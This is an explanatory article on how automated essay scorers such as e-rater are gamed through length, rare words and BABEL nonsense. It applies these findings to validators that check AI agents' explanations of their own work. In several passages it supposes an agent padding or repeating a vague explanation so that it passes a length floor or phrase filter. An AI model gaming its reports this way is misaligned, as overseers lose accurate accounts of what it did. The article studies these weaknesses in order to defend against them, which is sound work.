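# Why surface-feature checks on model explanations get gamed: the evidence from automated essay scoring

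## How machines score essays, and what an explanation check looks for

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to grade essays from their text. The program's makers want its grades to match those a trained human reader would give. The idea dates from the 1960s. Testing organisations adopted it because human readers are expensive and slow, and often disagree with one another. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE graduate admission test and the TOEFL test of English, has run its own scorer, e-rater, since 1999.

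According to ETS's *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?*, e-rater cannot read. It measures features that tend to accompany good writing, such as long words and few grammar errors, and calculates a grade from them. A writer can produce many of these features without writing well, and students, critics and ETS itself have tried to find out how much doing so can raise a grade. Their results are now also relevant to some of the software that checks what AI agents write about their own work, because it too accepts or rejects a text based on its surface features.

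### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page began the first such project, Project Essay Grade, at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In a 1966 article, quoted at length in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Page coined two words. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, and a "prox" is something a computer can measure that, one hopes, approximates the trin. Page's example was diction. A computer of 1966 could not judge whether a word was apt in its place, but it could check every word in an essay against a list of common words and calculate the share that were not on it. A student with better diction will probably use less common words, so that share could stand in for diction.

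Perelman, a critic of machine scoring at MIT, replaces Page's terms with the more common ones, construct and proxy. The construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, and the proxy is the measurable feature used in its place. Gaming means raising the score by changing the proxy without improving the construct. For example, a student might memorise twenty rare words and use them wherever they fit the grammar. Good-faith text is text that someone wrote to do the task, without considering how the scorer works.

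The first results were surprisingly good. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12, each graded by at least four teachers. The computer measured thirty proxes in each essay. Average word length had a correlation of .51 with the teachers' grades (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), the number of commas .34, and essay length .32. Whether an essay had a title was almost unrelated to its grade. All thirty proxes together had a correlation of .71. Page then fitted the program to 138 essays, had it grade 138 others, and printed the correlations between five judges, four teachers and the computer, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and a reader could not tell from them which judge was the computer.

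Page said openly that the aim was to simulate the rating "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". The programs largely ignored word order, so an essay with its sentences shuffled would have received much the same grade.

### From essay to score in e-rater

Modern scorers use better proxies than Page did, but their method is recognisably his. The second version of e-rater is the best documented of them, because *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes every feature it uses.

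| Feature | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Faults of each kind, relative to the number of words |
| Organization | How many discourse elements the essay has: thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas, conclusion |
| Development | The average length of those elements |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, by a standard index of word frequency |
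| Word length | The average number of characters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | How closely the essay's words resemble those in already graded essays at each score level |

The gap between name and count is widest for organization and development. To a teacher, a well-developed idea is one that the writer has backed with reasons and examples. The program has only the length of the passage. For organization, the 2006 version compared the elements it found with a standard five-paragraph essay and gave no credit for a fourth main point. In the form that Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, list, organization is simply the logarithm of the number of elements, and development the logarithm of their mean length. (Perelman equates an element with a paragraph. That isn't quite right: in Attali and Burstein's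 annotated sample, one paragraph holds three.)

Essay length also affects the score indirectly, through the error rates. Many essays contain no errors of a given kind, which makes the raw error rates awkward to handle statistically, so e-rater adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. As a result, if two essays have no errors, the longer one gets the lower error rate.

To turn the features into a score, the program first puts them on a common scale: it subtracts the average value of each feature and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely essays differ on it. It then multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up, and stretches the sum to fit the grading scale:

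$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the essay's value on feature $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that feature, and $w_i$ is its weight. The constants $a$ and $b$ give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human reader's. ETS usually sets the weights by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that comes closest to the grades human readers gave a set of essays. Experts can also set them by hand.

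An example with three features shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented and don't come from e-rater. Let $a$ be 3.5 and $b$ be 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Weight | First draft | Padded draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per discourse element | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 35 | 50 |
| Letters per word | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |

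The first draft is slightly short on development and slightly better than average on grammar. Its weighted sum is −0.25 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.05, which gives a score of 3.425, or 3 after rounding. The writer then restates every point in fifteen more words and changes "use" to "utilize" throughout. The weighted sum becomes 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, and the score is 5. The essay has no new idea in it. (Whether the real e-rater gives way so easily is a matter for experiment, and ETS ran the experiment.)

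An essay's score therefore depends a good deal on how the features are weighted. For *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) asked two committees of writing experts to divide 100 points among five dimensions of writing for two essay tasks taken by American eighth-graders. They compared the answers with the weights in a twelve-feature version of e-rater. The experts at first gave organization and development 36 to 38 points, compared with 14 in e-rater on one task and 9 on the other. The experts gave length 4 to 11 points, compared with 30 in e-rater. ETS had set that 30 by hand, rather than by regression, to keep length from counting too much.

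Bennett and Ben-Simon also scored the essays with the experts' weights in place of the fitted ones. One committee had chosen its final weights without seeing e-rater's, and scores from its weights matched the human grades exactly a good deal less often than scores from the fitted weights did. The weights that best reproduced readers' grades were therefore not the ones that writing experts would defend. Perhaps human readers respond to length more than experts think. Or perhaps the experts were weighting real organization and content, and the program could measure only proxies for them.

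### Why agreement is weak evidence

People usually defend automated scorers by showing that they agree with human readers, and e-rater does well on this measure. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* cites a study of a TOEFL essay task and a GRE essay task in which the program agreed with a human reader more closely than two human readers agreed with each other.

Attali and Burstein, who were arguing for e-rater, nonetheless thought this kind of evidence insufficient. A program that only counted words would agree with readers almost as well as readers agree with each other, but nobody would accept it as a test of writing. The first e-rater was close to such a program. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) found that the 1999 version explained little of the variation in readers' TOEFL grades beyond what length alone predicted, though a 2001 version did better. The dependence on length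 is partly a result of how the features are weighted. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) reported that weighting all features equally left the scores just as reliable and clearly less dependent on length.

Whether a word-counting program looks like a decent grader or a useless one also depends on the essays it is tested on. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that the correlation between length and human scores was .71 in one collection of graded essays, ASAP 2.0, and .18 in another, ELLIPSE. Squaring these correlations shows that length accounts for about half of the variation in grades in ASAP 2.0 and 3% in ELLIPSE.

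How well a program's scores agree with human scores therefore depends on the essays as well as the program. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* that two assessors can give the same mark while weighing entirely different evidence. As long as the two kinds of evidence occur together in the essays, the marks won't show the difference.

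Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What automated analyses of corpora can tell us about students' writing skills*, offer a decent explanation of why length, correct grammar and sound argument tend to appear in the same essays. Working memory is limited, so a writer who spells and builds sentences with ease has more attention left for ideas, and also gets more words down before time runs out. Deane and Quinlan, who were both then at ETS or recently connected with its research, say outright that the validity of e-rater's model relies on such correlations, because the program does not measure some aspects of writing at all.

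But that is true of people writing under exam conditions, not of text in general. Perelman compares the proxies to a wall of bookshelves, which suggests a well-read owner even though a decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

Zhong and colleagues found that e-rater gave higher average scores than professional GRE readers did to essays from each of the ten language models they tested, even though nobody was trying to fool it. Together the models wrote 2,000 essays on two GRE topics, and the readers did not know that a machine had written any of them. The gap was modest for the strongest models. Gemini's essays, for example, averaged 5.08 from e-rater and 4.78 from the readers. For Llama, an early open model, the averages were 4.04 and 1.82. The readers gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or more.

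Two years later, Jiangang Hao of ETS, one of the researchers on that study, denied in *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) that the result shows a flaw in e-rater. He argues that the program learned from human essays, in which polished language and good reasoning usually go together, and that language models have made polished language easy to produce. This account of the mechanism seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who has to rely on the score.

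The best evidence for e-rater comes from Attali and Burstein, who found almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays and compared the machine's score on one with a human score on the other. After a correction for the unreliability of both scores, the correlation was .97. This is much stronger evidence than agreement on single essays, and it is hard to explain unless e-rater and the human readers ranked the pupils in nearly the same order. But the essays came from pupils using Criterion, ETS's online writing service, and the study did not set out to include attempts to beat the program. In 1995, Page and a co-author had already listed, among the standard objections to machine scoring, that it might work only where everyone writes in good faith.

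ETS's partial answer is to flag essays whose machine scores may be unreliable. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) explain in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that e-rater flags essays that are, for instance, off-topic or too repetitive, and that in high-stakes tests a flagged essay typically goes to a human for review.

### Length floors and phrase filters

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Many agents also write explanations of what they did, why they did it, or what resulted. Someone who has to approve an agent's change to a program, or find out later why it deleted a file, may have little else they can read quickly.

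A validator is an automatic check that accepts or rejects such an explanation. Two very simple validators are the length floor and the phrase filter. A length floor rejects any text below a set number of characters or words. A phrase filter rejects text that contains a banned phrase, such as "various improvements", or lacks a required one, such as "because". Both take almost no computation and always give the same result for the same text.

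Suppose (this example is also invented) that a validator requires at least 80 characters and the word "because". An agent writes: "Fixed the off-by-one error in the date parser; all 14 tests pass." The validator rejects this because it has only 65 characters and no "because". The agent tries again: "I made this change because it was important to improve the overall quality of the code." This version has 87 characters and passes, although a reader learns less from it than from the first.

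Page's reasoning about diction applies to these rules with little change. An agent with something to report will probably need more than a few words and connect an action to a reason. The rules use a character count and the presence of a word as proxies for the construct, which is whether the explanation is true and tells the reader what they need to know. In one respect the validator has a weaker basis than e-rater, whose weights come from a comparison with human judgments. A developer can set a minimum length without looking at any explanation that a person has graded.

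Essay scoring and explanation checks also measure different things. ETS recommends e-rater for tasks that readers grade for the quality of the writing "rather than correctness of claims made in the response". With an agent's explanation, what matters is mostly whether the claims are correct. A checker can compare those claims with the agent's action record, which is the log of its tool calls and their outputs together with the files it produced. If the agent says that all 14 tests pass, the checker can look in the record to see whether they did. An essay on whether governments should fund risky research has no such record to check it against.

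It is unclear how far the history of essay scoring predicts what will happen to explanation checks. Some essay writers have scored well on the measured features without writing well, and agents may likewise pass a check without explaining well. It is also unclear which of the defences that worked in essay scoring would work for explanation checks.

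## Length and rare words: ETS's own attempts to fool e-rater

In 2006 Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study that had directly tested whether e-rater needs essays written in good faith, and it came from ETS. In that study, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), outsiders and ETS staff read a description of how the program worked and then wrote essays meant to get the wrong score. ETS researchers later tested a narrower trick, replacing ordinary words with rarer ones. As late as 2018, Cahill and colleagues wrote that the most common gaming strategies often relied on essay length and word frequency.

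### Twenty-seven people try to trick the program

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), an ETS volume, describes the 2001 study. The 27 writers included undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. Each received two GRE essay topics, an account of e-rater's techniques, and the cue words it looked for. For each topic, each writer was asked to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why. Not everyone wrote all four essays, and the total was 63.

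Two trained readers scored every essay on the GRE's scale from 1 to 6, using the real exam's criteria. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what any particular writer was trying to do. The researchers treated the average of the two readers' scores as the score the essay deserved, and used it to judge whether e-rater's score was too high or too low.

A year earlier, the same team had published a companion study of GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to trick e-rater. Comparing the two studies gives an idea of how much the tricks worsened e-rater's scoring.

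| | Students' essays | Essays meant to trick e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers within one point of each other | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater within one point of a reader | 93% | 65% |

The two readers agreed with each other almost as closely on the trick essays (a correlation of .82) as on the students' essays (.83 to .85). E-rater's correlation with the two readers on the trick essays was only .42 and .37. E-rater did come within a point of the readers 65% of the time, but that overstates how well it did. The readers' scores averaged about 3.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and if they were roughly bell-shaped, a program that gave every essay a 3 would have come within a point about as often.

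The writers made predictions for 54 of the 63 essays. The table shows how far e-rater's score was from the readers' average in the direction the writer wanted.

| Gap in the intended direction | Meant to score too high | Meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 points to just under 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| No gap, or a gap the other way | 4 | 14 |
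| Total | 30 | 24 |

ETS counts this as 26 successes out of 30 for the writers who wanted a high score and 10 out of 24 for those who wanted a low one. This slightly overstates the writers' success, because when two readers disagree by one point, their average falls on a half, which e-rater's whole-number score can't match. The readers gave different scores to nearly half of the essays, so many half-point gaps would have appeared without any trickery. Excluding half-point gaps, the writers inflated 20 scores out of 30 and deflated 6 out of 24.

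Copying the same set of paragraphs several times was the crudest method, and it produced some of the biggest gaps. It was about as effective to repeat one paragraph while slightly rewording its first sentence, swapping a few key words and reordering the other sentences. Other successful essays rambled, missed the point or argued badly, but used complex sentences and topic-related words. Cahill and colleagues also list sophisticated vocabulary and discourse cues, words such as "therefore" that signal how one passage relates to another.

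The formulas in the 2006 version of e-rater illustrate why copying works, though the version in the study was older and used more features. Suppose a writer takes a 200-word essay with three grammar errors and submits three copies of it as a single essay. The average word length and the rarity of the words stay the same. So does the resemblance to the vocabulary of good essays, because e-rater divides each word's count by the count of the essay's most frequent word, and copying triples both. The grammar score improves slightly because e-rater adds one to the error count before dividing by the number of words, so the rate falls from 4 in 200 words to 10 in 600, or from 2.0 to 1.7 per hundred. The number of main points also rises, up to the maximum that earns credit. Of the 2006 features, only style, which includes a check for overused words, is likely to get worse.

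Copying also comes closest in the study to a pure test of length, because it adds words and nothing else. ETS later added flags to e-rater that send essays with this kind of repetition to human readers. A minimum length for an agent's explanation can be gamed the same way, because an agent whose sentence is too short can write it twice.

Wendler and Bridgeman don't explain why inflating a score was so much easier than deflating one, but it is hard to write well without the features that e-rater rewards. A writer can easily inflate a score by putting those features into a bad essay. To deflate one, the writer needs an essay that lacks them but that two trained readers still admire. That is difficult because an essay that supports its points with examples tends to be long, and one that draws fine distinctions will need some uncommon words.

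The tricks may not have caused all of the inflated scores, though. In the companion study, e-rater gave fewer very high and very low scores than the readers did. A program that stays near the middle of the scale will overrate a terrible essay whether or not it contains a trick. It will also underrate a brilliant essay, but those are much harder to write on request. To separate this effect from the tricks, the study would have needed some bad essays without tricks.

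The result is therefore good evidence that informed people could get undeservedly high scores from the e-rater of the time, but we can infer little from it about how often students would do so, since they don't usually have ETS's briefing. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

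### Ten words in two hundred

The 2001 writers combined tricks as they liked, so nobody can tell how much rare words contributed by themselves. *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014), a later ETS study, isolated the effect of rare words. The researchers used a computer to replace up to 5% of the words in each of a set of real GRE essays, on eight topics, with longer, rarer synonyms, and compared e-rater's scores before and after.

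The simulation was meant to imitate a test taker who writes an essay normally and saves a few minutes at the end to swap in words from a memorised list. Each simulated test taker had a personal list, drawn from 701 candidate words, because graders would easily notice if everyone used the same ones. GRE essays run from roughly 100 to 500 words, so replacing 5% of the words requires a list of at most about 25, which even a weak student could learn.

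Cahill and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the study, report that the trick left the scores of 80 to 90% of the essays unchanged. Low-scoring essays had a 10 to 15% chance of gaining a point or more. The trick hurt high-scoring essays, whose chance of losing a point was in some cases almost 30%.

A rough calculation shows why so little happened. If 5% of the words become four letters longer, the essay's average word length rises by 0.2 letters. On the invented scale from the worked example above, where the standard deviation is 0.3 letters, that is a rise of 0.67 standard deviations. The final multiplier is still 1.5, but word length gets a weight of 0.08 here because its real weight in the 2006 models averaged less than a tenth. The essay therefore gains 0.67 × 0.08 × 1.5, or 0.08 of a point. E-rater then rounds to a whole number, so the reported score would change only for essays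 already within 0.08 of rounding up to the next score, or about one in twelve.

The losses are harder to explain. One likely cause is how e-rater detects grammar errors. According to Attali and Burstein, it looks for pairs of neighbouring words that occur much less often than expected from edited text. If a writer builds a sentence around "big" and then changes it to "prodigious", the new word may form a rare pair with the word next to it, and e-rater may count an error where there was none. A good essay has more to lose from this because it has few errors to begin with, and an essay that already has a 6 can't score any higher.

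Perelman objected that ETS had tested a very small change. In a 200-word essay, 5% is ten words. His own evidence comes from BABEL, a program that writes nonsense full of rare words. E-rater gave its output high scores.

ETS chose 5% because the study was about what an ordinary student could do from memory, and the design is good for that purpose. The two versions of each essay differ only in the swapped words, so any change in score must come from them. The results imply that a student with a short word list will seldom gain, and that a good writer shouldn't try it. But the experiment can't show what happens when a student replaces a fifth of the words, or replaces some words and also doubles the length of the essay, which is closer to what Perelman worries about. BABEL's scores show that a meaningless essay can do well with e-rater, but not how much rare words contribute, since BABEL's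 essays are also long and mostly grammatical.

The share of words replaced with rare ones probably matters a great deal, because of how e-rater seems to measure vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues list the vocabulary feature of the 2014 version under the name NWF_MEDIAN. If the name is accurate, the program ranks an essay's words by how common they are and takes the middle one. Replacing one word in twenty hardly changes the middle of the ranking, however rare the new words are. Once half the words are rare, the middle word is itself rare and the feature's value jumps, so an experiment that stops at 5% would miss this effect.

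### How much length counts

Length affects e-rater's scores more than vocabulary does. In the 2006 models, organization averaged more than a fifth of the total weight and development more than a tenth, while word rarity and word length each averaged less than a tenth. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* cites a 2008 study in which Attali and Powers, both of ETS, found organization and development so closely tied to word count that length could substitute for both.

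The program learned to reward length from human readers. In a timed exam, fluent writers write more, for the reasons Deane and Quinlan give, and readers give the longer essays better grades. The strength of the link between length and grade depends heavily on the conditions. Perelman compiled figures from College Board research reports, writing tests he had given at MIT, a 2010 study by Milo Beckman and an older result from a psychology course. The last column converts his percentages into correlations.

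| Time allowed | Variation in scores that length predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40 to 60% | .63 to .77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about .45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | .32 or less |
| No time limit, but a limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% | .13 |

Perelman concludes that the link between length and quality is almost entirely an artefact of making people write quickly about something they have hardly thought about. The trend fits the idea that in a short exam length mostly measures fluency. But the students, topics and graders also change from row to row, and people with three days to write can research their subject as well. In the last row, everyone has the same word limit, so most essays come out at a similar length, and something that barely varies can't predict much. It would be risky to infer from these figures an exact rate at which the effect of length fades.

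Longer essays usually contain more, so these correlations may reflect credit that readers give for the additional content rather than for length itself. Testing this would require varying an essay's length without changing its content. In *Wordiness*, a short ETS review, Powers (2005) proposed designs for studies of how far length threatens the validity of essay tests. The copied paragraphs of 2001 had already provided a partial answer for e-rater. Copying adds length without content, and e-rater scored the copied essays much higher than readers did.

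Later ETS research examined why e-rater and human readers differed in their average scores for some groups of GRE test takers. One reason the researchers suggested was that e-rater, in the words of Wendler and Bridgeman, "tends to overvalue long essays". Since human readers were the standard of comparison, e-rater seems to give more credit for length than they do. The general concern remains with newer technology. *Measuring What Matters—or What’s Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), a study of scorers based on large language models, starts from the observation that automated systems can match trained raters and still be vulnerable to features unrelated to what the test measures.

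If length raises scores, good short texts should score badly. Critics' favourite example is Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, but the report Perelman cites for it doesn't link the speech's low scores to its shortness. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron and a supporter of automated scoring, ran the speech through a scoring program, which gave it 2s and 3s out of 6. Perelman tells the story in a passage about length, notes that the speech is 271 words long, and says that Shermis used several early machines. Perelman's source, KCUR's radio report *Computers Grade Essays Fast ... But Not Always Well* (2012), mentions only one program, from an earlier generation, which colleges normally used for first-year students' writing. The report does say that scoring programs matched human grades less well on longer, more complicated responses. Its only explanation for Lincoln's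 scores comes from a history professor, who told Shermis that the speech is famous more for its context than for its words.

Lincoln's low score is weak evidence about length. He was not answering an exam question, and his vocabulary and sentences are those of 1863, so a program trained on student essays could have marked him down for several reasons. The report also gives no scores from human readers using the same scale. A better test would be to take a short essay that readers had given a 5 or 6, add sentences that contribute nothing, and see whether the machine's score goes up.

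The 2006 e-rater's formulas penalize short essays, even error-free ones, because the program adds one to every error count before taking the logarithm of the error rate. An error-free essay of 250 words therefore does worse than an error-free essay of 500 by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, on each of grammar, usage and mechanics. Each of these features had a standard deviation below 1, so the penalty is at least 0.69 standard deviations on each. Their weights are small, so this alone would rarely lower a score by a whole point.

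### Filler that sounds like argument

Copied paragraphs are easy to spot once somebody looks for them. Students can lengthen an essay less conspicuously with what ETS calls shell language, stock sentences that sound like argument and would fit almost any topic. An invented example is "This line of reasoning rests on several unstated assumptions, each of which deserves careful examination before we accept its conclusion." That sentence is padding unless the writer goes on to name the assumptions and examine them. A student can memorise a page of such sentences before the exam.

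Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built on a program that measures how much shell language an essay contains. They ran it on more than 200,000 GRE essays and checked its output against two scoring experts, with good results. They then used it to pick 96 essays, spread evenly across three levels of shell language and four score levels, and had two very experienced readers rescore them without the usual time pressure. If shell language deceives hurried readers, the original scores should exceed the new ones by the most in the essays with the most shell language.

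The researchers found no sign of this. The original scores were generally higher than the new ones, which suggests that readers are more lenient in normal operation, but shell language did not appear to be the cause. With only 96 essays, they could easily have missed a small effect.

The finding matters for e-rater because ETS sets the program's weights using readers' grades. If shell language had raised those grades, e-rater would have learned to reward it too. The study gives some assurance that e-rater didn't learn this from readers, but the program may well reward shell language anyway, because memorised sentences are usually free of errors and lengthen the essay.

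## BABEL: high scores for generated nonsense

The people who tried to trick e-rater in 2001 wrote their own essays, and most of their sentences made sense individually. Defenders of automated scoring used to answer such demonstrations by arguing that expert writers could fool a program but students could not. Perelman writes on his web page *BABEL Generator* that he decided to test this claim by using a computer, which is less intelligent than any student, to fool the programs.

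### Building the generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. They met once a week and had a working program after four weeks. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's published 2006 description of the features that ETS's e-rater program measured, so that BABEL's essays would contain those features.

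The user enters one to three words related to the exam question, and BABEL returns an essay of about 500 words. According to Cahill and colleagues, BABEL is based on the Dada Engine, a program that produces random text from a grammar (a set of rules for combining words and phrases). The published samples repeat the same patterns with different words: some noun has never been and never will be a certain adjective, the topic lies in one academic field and also in another, and the writer has learned something in a class on semiotics or reality.

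One essay that got a 6 from e-rater, the highest score, contains the sentence "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." It means nothing, but it does well on most of what e-rater measures:

- Its words average 6.3 letters, which is long for English prose, and several of them are uncommon.
- It has no spelling mistakes for the program to count.
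- The semicolon and the balanced second half help with sentence variety, which later versions of e-rater measure.
- "Curriculum" fits the exam question, so the essay looks as if it is on topic.

The sentence's grammar is poor, but e-rater misses many errors of this kind. Perelman cites research in which Criterion, the classroom version, found only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors.

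BABEL's essays received high scores from all four scoring programs the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, EASE (built at MIT for the online course provider edX) and My Access, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric. The team could not try BABEL on Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. A New York Times reporter had asked Pearson in 2012 to let Perelman test that program, and a Pearson vice president refused because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". By Perelman's account, ETS would give him direct access to e-rater only if it could review what he published and remove references to its products. So he paid for practice GRE tests on a website that scored them with e-rater.

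### Thirty-eight essays

Perelman published the scores and word counts of 38 BABEL essays from the practice site. Half answered the GRE's Issue task, which asks for an argument about a general claim, and half answered the Argument task, which asks for a critique of a short passage. Because e-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, he lengthened most of the essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

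| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Sixteen essays got a 6. Fourteen of them had between 950 and 999 words, and the other two had 896 and 922. Every essay got at least a 4 except one of 1,071 words, which e-rater did not score because it was too long. Top scores came with automatic comments, such as "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

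These figures are also useful evidence about length. BABEL's essays contain no ideas, so a longer one can't have earned its higher score by saying more. Perelman did not vary length systematically, and only four of the essays were short. But the exam topics don't explain the pattern, because on all four topics where a short essay got a 4, a longer one got a 6. On the "Bardville Theatre" passage, for example, a 536-word essay got a 4, while essays of 967 and 990 words got 6s.

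Other researchers have since tried BABEL on other scorers, with mixed results. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) ran its essays through five programs in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. On a task scored from 1 to 6, a scorer based on the language model BERT gave the essays 5.6 and EASE gave them 4.4, but two other neural networks gave them 2.5 and 2.0.

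Rare words don't explain all of these high scores. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) traced how individual words affected the scores given by two neural scorers. One scorer gave a BABEL essay 22 points out of 30, and the other gave it 18. In the second scorer, words such as "legerdemain" lowered the essay's score and common words raised it.

### ETS builds a detector

In 2018, Cahill and colleagues answered Perelman with a much larger experiment. They took 100 exam questions, 20 from each of five writing tasks, and had BABEL write at least 1,000 essays on each question. They give the total as 106,239, although their counts for the five tasks add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none.

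The 2016 version had new features for coherence, grammaticality and the use of sources. It gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but scores barely changed on a fourth and didn't change on the fifth. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

They then trained a detector on e-rater's own features, using 87,422 BABEL essays and 77,648 good-faith essays with similar e-rater scores. The detector was a random forest, which classifies each essay by a vote among many decision trees, each applying a series of tests to the feature values. It made no mistakes on another 41,260 essays.

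A perfect result is less surprising given how different the two groups were. Cahill and colleagues compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Feature | Statistic across the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.00 |
| Grammaticality | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Organization | 0.39 to 0.77 |
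| Development | 0.26 to 0.77 |
| Mechanics | 0.21 to 0.37 |

A single cut-off on the vocabulary feature would have separated the groups almost perfectly. The test essays also came from the same generator as the training essays, so the 100% result applies to BABEL essays and not to nonsense in general.

The researchers ran the detector on 434,656 essays from actual tests to check whether it also flagged real students' work.

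| Task | Real essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A: argue a position (graduate admission) | 70,874 | 1 |
| B: evaluate an argument (graduate admission) | 71,023 | 1 |
| C: argue a position (teacher training) | 10,749 | 0 |
| D: give an opinion (English proficiency) | 142,888 | 12 |
| E: compare two sources (English proficiency) | 139,122 | 76 |
| Total | 434,656 | 90 |

The paper's abstract lists 76 flagged essays, but that count covers only task E. According to the abstract, human readers had given every flagged essay either a 1 or no valid score. In the full results, 58 of the 90 flagged essays had a zero or no score, 31 had a 1, and one had a 2. Neither error affects the conclusion, since the detector flagged about one real essay in 4,800 and nearly all of those were very weak.

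The paper reprints one flagged essay whose writer calls the reading section the "perusing" section and makes similar odd substitutions elsewhere, along with many spelling mistakes. It reads as if someone had replaced ordinary words with near-synonyms, perhaps in a text memorised beforehand. At least one student seems to have produced something that resembles BABEL's output on e-rater's features, even though no student will reproduce that output in an exam.

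### A feature's value and its plausibility

E-rater gave high scores to essays that its own features could identify as abnormal. Cahill and colleagues suggest that this happened because e-rater uses only the value of each feature, not how that value compares with the usual distribution. The scoring formula supports this explanation. It is a weighted sum, so if longer words raise the score a little, much longer words raise it a lot.

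On the invented scale used earlier, words average 4.5 letters with a standard deviation of 0.3, so an essay whose words average 5.7 letters is four standard deviations above the mean. If average word length followed a bell curve, only about one essay in 32,000 would be that far above the mean. This ought to make a reader suspicious, but with a weight of 0.08 and a multiplier of 1.5, the regression adds 4 × 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.48 of a point to the essay's score.

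Extreme vocabulary only partly explains BABEL's high scores. The 2006 models gave much more weight to organization and development than to vocabulary, and BABEL's essays overlapped with real ones on those two features. Some of that overlap probably arose because ETS had picked good-faith essays with similar scores. Still, BABEL seems to have done well by combining very unusual words with a fairly normal structure, and Perelman's longer essays scored even higher.

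A program can also measure plausibility directly. A common way is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from the average of ordinary texts:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of an essay's feature values, $\mu$ the list of their averages, and $\Sigma$ the matrix showing how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean, in either direction. With several, an unusual combination of values also increases the distance. Suppose two features have a correlation of .5. An essay two standard deviations above average on both has a $D^2$ of 5.3, while one that is two above on the first and two below on the second has a $D^2$ of 16.

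*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (Das, Vadi and Yadav, 2024) applied this distance to the internal representations of a BERT-based scorer. The detector was trained only on ordinary essays. It was evaluated on a measure that combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.997 on BABEL essays in one collection and 0.931 in another, but only about 0.75 on real answers padded with excerpts from famous speeches. The speeches are normal English, so they make an essay look much less strange than BABEL's sentences do.

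The same distinction applies to explanation checks. A length floor checks only the character count, so an agent that writes 8,000 characters about a one-line change passes as easily as one that writes 90. A developer could instead compare each explanation with the usual length for a change of that size and question any that are far too short or long. This would catch the 8,000-character explanation but not a sentence about improving the overall quality of the code, because agents and people write such sentences all the time.

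### Do the words belong together?

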